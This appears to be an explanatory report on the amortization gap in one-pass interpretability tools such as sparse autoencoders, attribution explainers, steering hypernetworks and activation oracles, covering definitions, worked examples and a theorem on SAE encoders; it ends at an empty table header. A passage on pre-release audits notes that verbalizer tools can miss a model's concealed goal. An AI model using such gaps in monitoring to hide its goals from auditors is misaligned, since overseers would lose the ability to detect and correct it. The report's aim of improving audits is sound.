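# The amortization gap in one-pass interpretability tools

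## Answering questions about a model in one forward pass

Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a trained neural network represents and which of those drive its output. Much of the work consists of answering queries, each asking for an explanation of one thing, such as an internal state of the model, a single prediction, or a concept the model might use. The older method, per-instance optimization, solves an optimization or search problem from scratch for each query. Many newer tools instead use a network trained in advance to answer every query in a single run (a forward pass). This makes the tools fast, but it may also make them less accurate. The amortization gap is how much less accurate the one-pass answer is than the best answer of the same form to the same query.

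### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in words, turns them into long lists of numbers, works with those lists, and puts out words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's post for general readers, introduces the subject in roughly this way. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token position has its own list of numbers, often several thousand long. That list, treated as a vector, is an activation. A conversation of 1,000 tokens passing through 50 layers produces 50,000 activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at billions of individual numbers.

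Nobody reads such a list number by number. The working assumption is that the meaningful units are features. A feature is a property the model represents, for instance that a text is in French or that a sentence is about a certain famous person, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum:

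activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Wᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The linearity assumption covers only the last step, in which the model records a result by adding a vector. The result itself, such as whether a text is in French, is a complicated function of the text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define, and they considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

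Models probably represent many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If a model had fewer features than dimensions, it could give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, and we could read a feature by measuring the activation along its direction. A space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at exact right angles, but as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt explain in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it has room for exponentially more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, several others look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are rare, because rare features are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of rarity in a tiny network that had to represent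 five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but began to store extra ones, in directions that weren't at right angles, when features were mostly inactive.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions on the set of directions. There are far more directions than dimensions, any two are nearly at right angles, and each activation uses only a few.

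Superposition makes optimization useful for reading an activation. For example, three features might share two dimensions, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). (The overlap is exaggerated to keep the numbers small.) The activation (0.6, 0.8) could then be either one unit of c or 0.6 of a plus 0.8 of b. Measuring along each direction in turn gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features look present. The assumption that few features are active at once favours c alone, but finding that answer requires comparing combinations of features, and thousands of directions have a great many combinations.

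### Paying once

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the technical use of the word to research on probabilistic inference, which means working out what is likely given what one has observed. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that do heavy computation upfront so that they can answer a wide range of queries quickly.

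A year later, Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human reasoning. They pointed out that almost all widely used inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. People do not seem to work like that. Their example is a puzzle picture of a dalmatian, which most viewers struggle to make out the first time but recognize instantly afterwards. Exact repeats are unusual, though, and Gershman and Goodman use the term amortized inference for the problem of reusing earlier work on related queries. They also remarked that a system with limited memory should store frequent inferences before rare ones. This makes sense for a brain, but it is a little worrying for anyone inspecting a model for something rare.

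Amos gives the general form. Write q for a query, a for a candidate answer, and L(a; q) for the loss, a number that is lower for better answers. Per-instance optimization looks for

a*(q) = the answer a that minimizes L(a; q)

and starts again when the next q arrives. Amortization puts a network g in place of the search. Its builders adjust g's parameters over a large set of training queries until the average of L(g(q); q) is low. Alternatively, they solve some queries the slow way and train g to copy the solutions. Either way, answering a new query afterwards just means running g. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it has no access to the loss when it answers, and semi-amortized if it goes on consulting the loss, typically over several steps. One-pass tools are fully amortized. Refinement, which starts from the one-pass answer and improves it with some per-instance optimization, is semi-amortized.

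Per-instance optimization handles each query separately, but training fits one set of parameters to do well on average across all queries, so common queries count most. Amos's rule of thumb is that full amortization tends to work best when solutions are predictable from the query, an answer consists of at most hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the range of queries is not too large. The range of free-form questions about a language model is very large.

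Amortization can still save an enormous amount of time. Amos gives an example from a variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model, in which the amortized network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. But the network also takes time to train. *Learn to Rank* (2026) calculates the break-even point for a tool that explains an image classifier's predictions. Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). The tool recovers that time after roughly 1,200 explanations when compared with a method that optimizes each explanation separately, and after about 19,000 when compared with the fastest of the three methods tested.

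### Four families of tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned set, the dictionary. The per-instance counterpart is sparse coding. Given an activation x and a dictionary D, a solver looks for the coefficients α that minimize

‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term measures how far the sum is from the activation. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. In the example above, the sizes add up to 1 for c alone and 1.4 for the mixture of a and b, so the solver selects c. As O'Neill and colleagues describe, an SAE replaces the solver with an encoder that computes all the coefficients using one matrix multiplication, an added constant vector and a simple nonlinear function.

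An attribution explainer scores how much each part of an input, such as a word in a review or a patch of an image, contributed to one prediction. Many of these tools aim at Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide credit among players. Here the players are the parts of the input. A part's score is a weighted average of how much the model's output changes when that part is added to each subset of the other parts. An input of 20 parts has about a million subsets, so sampling methods such as KernelSHAP evaluate some of them and estimate the rest. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues point out in *FastSHAP* (2021) that KernelSHAP must still solve a separate least-squares problem for each prediction. They trained a network that outputs all the scores at once.

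A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. A simple way to make one is to take the difference between two averages. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted the mean activation on questions a model could answer from the mean on questions it could not, and got a vector that pushes the model towards abstaining. Supervised methods that target a specific behaviour need data, and often a training run, for every new vector. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another component's parameters, can replace those runs. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built one that turns a steering instruction in ordinary language into a vector. By October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, had given hypernetworks their own category.

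A hypernetwork can also output a subspace, a small set of directions that together represent one concept. To test a candidate subspace for "birth year", a researcher runs a model on a sentence about Albert Einstein, replaces the part of the activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from a sentence about Marie Curie, and checks whether the model now gives Curie's birth year. The older method trains a subspace for each concept and repeats the training at every layer and token where the concept might be represented. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork that takes a description of the concept, picks the token positions within a layer, and constructs the subspace.

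A verbalizer is a language model trained to take activations as input and put their content into words. Without one, answering a question like "does the model represent this user as a doctor?" requires a probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect that one property, or a pipeline of other tools tuned to the task. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes another earlier approach, in which hand-designed agents form hypotheses about a model's activations and test them one by one. Karvonen and colleagues train verbalizers, which they call activation oracles, to accept arbitrary questions in natural language. Some verbalizers take no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one to describe an activation well enough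 for a second network to reconstruct it. A verbalizer writes its answer token by token, but this still counts as one run because no step compares candidate answers or improves them.

| Family | Query | One-pass answer | Per-instance method it replaces | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoders | One activation | Coefficients on the dictionary's directions | Sparse coding, solved for each activation | Squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty |
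| Attribution explainers | One prediction on one input | A score for each part of the input | Shapley sampling, with many model runs per prediction | Weighted squared error between the summed scores of a subset and the model's output on it |
| Hypernetworks | A concept or instruction in words, often with a prompt | A steering vector or a subspace | Training one vector or subspace per concept, sometimes with a search over locations | Error in predicting the output text that the intervention should produce |
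| Verbalizers | One or more activations, usually with a question | Text | A probe, or a search, built for each question | Error in predicting known answers, or squared error of the rebuilt activation |

SAEs and Shapley explainers use the same loss as the methods they replace, so the old and new methods are fairly easy to compare. Verbalizers are harder to compare with probes because a verbalizer outputs sentences, while a probe outputs only yes or no.

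### What speed buys, and what an auditor might lose

The obvious reason to want speed is volume. A thousand conversations of the size mentioned earlier produce 50 million activations, and a solver that took a tenth of a second for each would run for about two months. For attribution, the thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports measured times of about 3.47 seconds per text for KernelSHAP on a small language model with 200 samples, and under 50 milliseconds for an amortized replacement. At those rates, a million texts would take about 40 days with KernelSHAP and less than 14 hours with the replacement. One standard implementation of KernelSHAP took about 183 seconds for a single Yelp review.

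Audits are another reason to answer questions in one forward pass. An auditor examining a model before its release does not know in advance what there is to find, and often chooses the next question based on the last answer. If every question needs its own labelled data and training run, the auditor will skip most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* goes further, proposing to train specialized AI assistants to do interpretability, partly because more data and compute can always improve them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) already refers to an "emerging paradigm".

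The possible loss in answer quality is harder to see than the gain. When an iterative solver fails on a query, the objective it was minimizing often stays high, and the user can check it. A one-pass tool returns an answer in the same form whether that answer is close to the best available or far from it, and a verbalizer's answer is just as fluent either way. Anyone can compute an SAE's reconstruction error afterwards, although a small total error may still hide one missing feature. When a verbalizer answers a free-form question, there may be no error to compute, because the auditor does not know the right answer.

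*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether the oracle can put it into words. An auditor who asks about a model's concealed goal can get a bland reply even when the goal is present in the activation, and would then mistake the oracle's failure for a fact about the model.

Tools can also report too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found explanations with plausible but false details, such as a specific king the text never mentions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* raises the possibility that an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text alone, in which case the auditor learns little more than they would from reading the text. In *HyperDAS*, Sun and colleagues discuss the concern that a sufficiently powerful tool may inject new information into the model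 it is supposed to interpret.

These are all failures of fidelity, the match between an explanation and what the model represents or does. Answering in one pass may not be the cause of all of them. A slow, thorough search might produce some of the same errors, because the loss that a tool minimizes is only a proxy for fidelity, and an explanation can have a low loss and still be wrong about the model.

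## How the gap is defined and what it is made of

For a single query q, the amortization gap is

G(q) = L(g(q); q) − L(a*(q); q)

Here g(q) is the network's answer and a*(q) is the best answer of the allowed form. The gap cannot be negative, because g(q) also has the allowed form and no answer of that form has a lower loss than a*(q).

Suppose there are three overlapping directions, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the sparsity weight λ is 0.1, and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The best answer, which the solver finds, uses only c, with a coefficient of 0.95. Its squared error is 0.0025 and its penalty is 0.095, so its loss is 0.0975. If an encoder instead outputs 0.6 of a plus 0.8 of b, the reconstruction is perfect but the penalty is 0.14, so the gap is 0.14 − 0.0975 = 0.0425. Comparing only reconstruction errors would make the encoder look better than the solver.

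Because both answers must have the same form, the amortization gap excludes loss that comes from the form itself, which is called the approximation gap. Suppose the activation had a third coordinate, 0.5, and no direction in the dictionary had a component along it. Every answer would then have an extra squared error of 0.25, whether it came from the encoder or the solver. More computation at query time cannot reduce this loss, though a different dictionary might.

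A verbalizer might be allowed to produce any text of up to 100 words, which is too many texts to search exhaustively. The gap still exists, but a researcher can only bound it from below, by finding a text with a lower loss than the verbalizer's.

### Measurements in variational autoencoders

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separated the approximation gap from the amortization gap and measured both. A variational autoencoder treats an image as generated from a few dozen hidden numbers. A decoder network turns the hidden numbers into an image, and an encoder network infers the hidden numbers from an image. Many settings of the hidden numbers could have produced the same image, so the exact answer is a probability distribution over those settings, often with a complicated shape. The encoder outputs a simpler distribution, typically an independent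 bell curve for each hidden number. The approximation gap is how much worse the best-fitting bell curves are than the exact distribution. The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's bell curves are than the best-fitting ones.

Cremer and colleagues ran a separate optimization for each of 1,000 training images (100 for the hardest dataset) to find the best-fitting curves. They measured losses in nats, a unit of log-probability. On handwritten digits, the amortization gap was 1.34 nats and the approximation gap was 1.43. The figures were 4.22 and 3.06 on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 and 14.75 on simplified colour photographs. So on the harder images, the encoder caused more loss than the restriction to bell curves.

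This balance may not carry over to interpretability, because a decoder trains alongside its encoder and adapts to it. In a digit model that had trained with bell curves, switching to the best distributions from a more flexible family gained only 0.43 nats. In a model that had trained with the flexible family, going back to bell curves cost about 23. A language model does not adapt to the tool that explains it, so the approximation gap could well be larger there. (An SAE's dictionary does adapt to its encoder.)

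The amortization gap also depended heavily on the encoder. Widening its hidden layers from 200 to 500 units cut the gap to 1.11 nats on digits and 3.09 on clothing. In a separate test on digits with a fixed decoder, a linear encoder had a gap of 43.22. An SAE's encoder is nearly that simple, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that it cannot always match sparse coding.

### When one network could match the search

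In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) give two conditions for closing the gap completely. A function must exist that maps the network's input to the best answer, and the network must be expressive enough to represent that function. The first condition fails whenever two queries give the network the same input but have different best answers.

They proved that, for probabilistic models in general, such a function exists only if the model is a simple hierarchical one. In these models, each observation has its own hidden variable, and observations affect each other's hidden variables only through shared parameters. When the function exists, it can be very compact. In one linear example, three learned numbers are enough to give the best answer for each of 10,000 observations.

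In their time-series example, each hidden variable depends on the current observation and the previous one. A network that received only the current observation could not close the gap even with 20 units per hidden layer, while one that received both closed it with four. In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state depends on the one before, so every observation carries some information about every hidden state, and the network generally needs the whole series as input. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) likewise finds that a network without some of the relevant inputs has to compromise between cases that differ only in the missing inputs, and that extra capacity does not help.

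An ordinary SAE meets the existence condition because its loss for an activation depends only on that activation. An image SAE from Mencattini and colleagues would not meet it if its encoder worked on one patch at a time. Its loss is lower when neighbouring patches agree, so the best coefficients for a patch depend on the patches around it. Their encoder therefore also takes the neighbouring patches as input. Verbalizers can have the same problem. If the answer to a question depends on something in layer 40, training cannot teach a verbalizer to read it from layer 20 unless layer 20 already contains it.

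### Capacity, shift and training shortfall

For a tool in use, the figure of interest is the average of G over deployment queries, the ones that people actually ask. To see where that average comes from, fix the network's architecture and size and compare four average losses, all measured on the deployment queries:

- 0.20 for the best answers, which a perfect solver would find query by query
- 0.25 for the network that does best on the deployment queries
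- 0.32 for the network that does best on the training queries
- 0.35 for the network that training actually produced

The gap is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and it splits into the three steps between these numbers.

| Term | Example | Can it be negative? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | No | Larger or better-suited network |
| Shift | 0.32 − 0.25 = 0.07 | No | Broader training data |
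| Training shortfall | 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03 | Yes | Longer or better training |

Capacity cannot be negative because no network beats the best answer to any query. Shift cannot be negative because 0.25 is the lowest loss that any network of this class reaches on the deployment queries. Training shortfall can be negative, because a network that is not the best on the training queries may still do better on the deployment queries than the one that is. If the trained network had a loss of 0.30 there, the shortfall would be −0.02 and the gap 0.10.

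Other researchers use similar splits under other names. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) study networks that take a small table of labelled data and predict a missing label in one pass. They divide the error into approximation, estimation and optimization. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) traces the same three errors to limited capacity, finite training data and imperfect training. In this report, estimation error counts as shift, because a finite set of training queries differs from the deployment queries even if both come from the same source.

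The meaning of "amortization gap" also varies. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) uses it for the capacity term alone and counts imperfect training as a separate optimization gap. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, use it for the difference between a network's average loss and its accuracy on the case at hand.

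The remedies in the table interact. A larger network reduces the capacity term, but it can also overfit its training queries, which increases shift. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder had a smaller gap on training images but overfitted, and did worse on held-out images than a smaller encoder with a more flexible family of distributions. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity for this reason.

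Changing the architecture can reduce the gap more than adding units. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) examines networks that condense a set of data points into one summary. When the summary was a plain average, ten times as many data points cut the gap by a factor of about 6, compared with about 56 when the summary also kept products of features. Sometimes the limitation may be the single pass. In *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), a network that predicted the solution directly did substantially worse than networks that worked towards it in steps. The paper concludes that one-shot predictors are the wrong class of model for the problem, although imperfect training could also explain part of that network's poor result.

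Longer training can also worsen results on new data. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on digits for 1,000 passes through the data. The loss on training images kept falling while the loss on test images rose. Most of the rise disappeared when they froze the decoder and refitted the encoder on the test images, so the encoder was mainly responsible. In the terms used here, the network had a negative training shortfall early on, and further training removed it. To give the encoder more varied data, they trained it on a mixture of real images and images sampled from the decoder, and equal parts worked well.

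Kelly and colleagues instead narrow the training data. They care about one observation, so they give less weight to simulated cases far from it. Broad training data can be mostly useless. In one neuron model they cite, 99.98% of simulated cases contained undefined features. Broader data therefore helps only if the added cases resemble what people will ask about. An auditor usually does not know in advance what that will be, so narrowing the data is risky.

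### Two ways to mismeasure the gap

Nobody has a*(q) itself. Researchers have a solver's answer, â(q), so what they measure is

L(g(q); q) − L(â(q); q) = G(q) − [L(â(q); q) − L(a*(q); q)]

The bracketed term is the solver's excess loss. It cannot be negative, so the measured difference is never larger than the true gap, and a poor solver makes a one-pass tool look closer to optimal than it is.

The simplest way to get a bad solver is to stop it early. In the example above, a solver that stopped at 0.28 instead of 0.20 would give a measured gap of 0.07, less than half the true value. Hülskamp and colleagues point to a real case from 2021, in which Müller and colleagues found that a one-pass network did better than a sampling method that should approach the exact answer if it runs long enough. When Hülskamp and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer sampler and a large amount of computing,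 the sampler did slightly better than the network. Their sampler also ran for a finite time, so the true gap may be somewhat larger than the one they measured.

Margossian and Blei suggest checking informally for a gap by running a few steps of refinement and seeing whether the loss improves. An improvement proves that there was a gap, but there may still be one if the loss doesn't improve, because on a difficult problem it may take many steps to do so.

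Even a solver that runs to the end can do worse than a shared network, because it can overfit. This cannot happen in sparse coding with a fixed dictionary, where the activation and the dictionary determine the whole loss function. But a steering vector has to work on any prompt, and the solver has only a limited set of prompts for each concept. It may find a vector that is excellent on those prompts and mediocre on new ones. A shared network has learned from thousands of other concepts and may do better on the new prompts. The measured difference is then negative, even though G, defined with the loss averaged over all prompts, is not.

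The *HyperSteer* results from Sun and colleagues include negative differences of this kind, though overfitting may not explain all of them. On fresh prompts to a small Gemma model, their best network scored 0.742 (higher is better), while vectors trained separately for each concept scored 0.509. But that network also takes the prompt as input and can produce a different vector for each prompt, so its output does not have the same form as one fixed vector per concept. A version that takes only the steering instruction as input scored 0.512, almost the same as the separately trained vectors.

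### Three sorts of unfamiliar query

The average gap can be small even when some queries have a very large one. Three kinds of query are likely candidates for a large gap, and they should enlarge different terms.

A rare feature seldom comes up in training, so errors on it add little to the training loss. If the network has no spare capacity, even the best network for the training queries will handle the feature badly. When an auditor then asks about it far more often than it came up in training, the resulting error counts as shift. If the network does have spare capacity, the best network for the training queries would get the feature right. The error is then a training shortfall, because training puts little pressure on the network to correct it.

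Hülskamp and colleagues found a pattern that fits a training shortfall. Adding training data cut the estimation error by a factor of 30 to 50, but independently trained networks still disagreed about some predictions. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, the disagreement rate fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Making the networks six times larger also helped only a little. The disagreement was concentrated on a small share of inputs, which the researchers think were probably rare in training, though they did not check this directly.

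A new combination consists of known parts that never appeared together in training. Many networks could do equally well on the training queries and still differ on the combination, so we should mainly expect shift. The amount depends on the architecture, and a network that handles each part separately may need no examples of the combination. When features have overlapping directions, though, the encoder has to identify which ones are present. If one matrix multiplication cannot do that, the capacity term grows as well, and more examples of the combination would not reduce it.

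When a new kind of feature resembles nothing in training, the network has to extrapolate, and shift has no obvious upper limit. Kelly and colleagues note that such extrapolation often gives overconfident or misleading answers. However, networks trained on sufficiently diverse data sometimes generalize well beyond it. Hülskamp and colleagues found that their independently trained networks disagreed more on data that the training process could not have generated. Disagreement might therefore serve as a warning when no solver is available, though it would miss any error that all the networks share.

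Part of the loss on a new kind of feature may have a cause other than amortization. If an SAE's dictionary has no direction for the feature, sparse coding with that dictionary will miss it too. The amortization gap could then be close to zero even on the query where the tool fails most badly.

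## What a sparse autoencoder's encoder cannot recover

Even with a perfect dictionary, measuring an activation along each direction in turn is unreliable when directions overlap. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, write the measurement along direction i as

αᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (overlap between i and j) × αⱼ

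The first term is the coefficient we want, and the rest is interference. A sparse-coding solver removes the interference over many steps, while an SAE's encoder has only one step to do it.

### How a solver finds the coefficients

Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding in 1996 to explain how the visual cortex represents natural images. The full method also learns the dictionary. It alternates between solving for the coefficients and adjusting the dictionary, keeping one fixed while it updates the other.

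With the dictionary fixed, the loss to minimize is ‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, as before. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction Dα from the activation x. What remains is the residual.
2. Measure the residual along every direction, and add a fixed fraction of each measurement to that direction's coefficient.
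3. Move every coefficient towards zero by a small fixed amount, stopping at zero.

In one line, with η for the step size:

α ← shrink(α + 2ηDᵀ(x − Dα), ηλ)

The subtraction in step 1 deals with the interference. It removes from the residual the part of the activation that one direction already accounts for, so that part no longer adds to the coefficients of overlapping directions.

This can be slow. With the earlier directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8), λ = 0.1 and η = 0.25, the first round gives coefficients of 0.275, 0.375 and 0.475, so all three features look present. After that, the shrinkage subtracts slightly more from the coefficients of a and b than the residual adds, so they fall by about 0.003 and 0.004 per round, while c's rises by 0.005. The coefficients of a and b take about 95 rounds to reach zero, after which c's settles at 0.95, the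 best answer.

FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, adds momentum by starting each round from a point a little further along the direction of the last move. After k rounds, the upper bound on the gap between its loss and the minimum is proportional to 1/k², compared with 1/k for ISTA. Making the bound 100 times smaller therefore takes 10 times as many rounds with FISTA and 100 times as many with ISTA.

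### One step in place of many

The standard SAE encoder computes

α = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If we allow only non-negative coefficients, ISTA's first round has the same form, because it starts from zero and so just multiplies the activation by a matrix, subtracts a constant and removes the negatives. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats each round of ISTA as a layer of a neural network, which makes the SAE encoder a single learned layer. Training can find better values of W and b than ISTA would use. But the encoder never gets to compare its reconstruction with the activation and correct itself.

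Doubling the size of the dictionary is always enough to make up for the restriction to non-negative coefficients. Classical sparse coding allows negative coefficients, so a single direction can represent both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", an example from *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026). A non-negative code needs two opposite directions to do this.

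### The theorem

With more directions than dimensions, many different codes can produce the same activation. Compressed sensing is the theory of when the sparse one among them is unique and possible to find. Its usual condition, the restricted isometry property, as Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, states it, is that

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖Ds‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for some δ between 0 and 1 and every sufficiently sparse code s. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so it cannot squash two different ones together. Dictionaries with this property exist when the number of dimensions M is at least of the order of K log(N/K), where N is the number of features and K is the most that can be active at once. The solver then recovers the code exactly by choosing, among all codes that reproduce the activation, the one whose coefficients have the smallest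 total size.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that under these conditions, with M < N and K at least 2, an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity has a nonzero amortization gap. So the encoder fails on some activations even though a solver would get them all right.

To see why, we can take N activations that each contain exactly one feature and write the encoder's pre-activations (its values before the ReLU) in an N × N table, with one row per activation. If we ignore the constant b for now, the encoder computes every row from only M numbers through the same linear map, so the table has rank at most M, meaning that at most M of its rows are linearly independent.

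For the encoder to be right, each diagonal entry must equal the true coefficient, and every other entry must be zero or negative, since the ReLU sets negatives to zero. A low-rank table can meet these conditions when each activation contains one feature, but not when activations can contain two. Because the map is linear, the row for features 1 and 2 together is the sum of their separate rows. Its first entry is feature 1's true coefficient plus the first entry of feature 2's row. This sum must still equal feature 1's coefficient, so the first entry of feature 2's row must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so only the diagonal entries can be nonzero. Such a table has rank N, which is larger than M.

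The theorem is consistent with earlier work by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), which showed that simple ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. As O'Neill and colleagues explain, those results assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution. They also guarantee only approximate recovery, or recovery with high probability, while the theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse code. The theorem does not apply to networks with several layers, which can refine their first estimate.

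The theorem does not give the size of the gap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) come closer in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, which studies how many dimensions a model needs for a linear map to read every coefficient to within a small error. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas the number needed for compressed sensing grows only linearly. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the readout makes no significant difference. An encoder's errors can therefore be very small when dimensions are plentiful. When the number of dimensions falls between the two requirements, a solver can succeed where the encoder makes sizeable errors on at least some codes.

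### Three directions in a plane

The failure occurs in a small example that includes the constant b and uses non-negative codes, so signs play no part. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, so that they sum to zero. At most two features are active at once.

The encoder's first output is ReLU(w·x + b). It must be 1 on the input d₁, so w·d₁ + b = 1. It must also be 1 on d₁ + d₂ and on d₁ + d₃, so w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. Since d₂ and d₃ point in different directions in the plane, only w = 0 satisfies both equations. Then b = 1, and this output is 1 for every input, including d₂ + d₃, where it should be 0.

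Per-instance optimization gets all four inputs right. Because the three vectors sum to zero, adding the same amount t to every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged. The codes that reproduce d₂ + d₃ are therefore (t, 1 + t, 1 + t), and the smallest non-negative one has t = 0. (This is for a vanishingly small λ. A larger one shrinks the coefficients a little.)

A trained encoder would probably compromise, for instance by measuring along d₁ itself.

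| Input | Correct first coefficient | w = 0, b = 1 | w = d₁, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₁ + d₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d₁ + d₃ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d₂ + d₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On these inputs, the compromise detects the right features and gets only their strengths wrong. On others, it can miss a weak feature next to a strong one. For 0.3d₁ + d₂, the measurement along d₁ is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the encoder marks feature 1 as absent. No choice of w and b avoids all such errors, because feature 1 is present within 120 degrees of d₁ on either side, a range of 240 degrees, and a linear map with a threshold can only divide the plane along a straight line.

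Newer SAEs use other nonlinearities. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the same argument applies. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations, which makes the outputs depend on each other. It still fails here because the same reasoning fixes all three pre-activations at 1, so TopK cannot distinguish between them.

Vafaii and colleagues extended the theorem to noisy activations with features that are either on or off. They proved that if a feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single linear measurement gives the exact probability that the feature is present. The result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and several other common encoders, but not to TopK.

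They illustrate the reason with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, it probably rained, and the sprinkler becomes less likely even though it never reaches the roof. How much the roof should count depends on how wet the lawn is, but a single linear measurement has to give the roof the same weight every time.

### Tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues first tested for the amortization gap on synthetic activations, for which they knew the true features. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. K log(N/K) is about 5 here, so 8 dimensions should be enough for a solver. They scored each method by matching its features to the true ones and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score would be 1.

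They ran the comparison in three settings:

- With the true codes available for training, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
- With the true dictionary given but not the codes, deeper encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Starting from the SAE's answer and optimizing it for each activation did best of all.
- With neither given, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than any of the one-pass encoders, and the deeper encoders were only slightly ahead of the SAE.

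Only the setting with a given dictionary isolates the amortization gap. In the last setting, each method learns its own dictionary, so differences between the methods reflect errors in both the codes and the dictionary directions.

When the numbers of features and dimensions were varied, sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every case, and by a larger margin where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. This fits the theorem, since a solver has less of an advantage when the problem has no unique sparse answer.

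A larger replication used 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, with 500,000 training examples. The gap between the SAE encoder and the deeper encoders was slightly larger than in the smaller experiment. But this run supplied the true codes and included no solver, so it gives only a lower bound on how far the SAE encoder was from the best answers.

### The GPT-2 test

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Each learned a dictionary of 16,896 directions in a 768-dimensional space. The first was an ordinary SAE, the second had an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and the third solved for the coefficients with the locally competitive algorithm, a per-instance solver from the sparse-coding literature.

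The interpretability test used 500 random features from each method. The language model GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature based on the text that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted. A perfect score is 1.

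| Method | Normalized reconstruction error | Average active features | Median interpretability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
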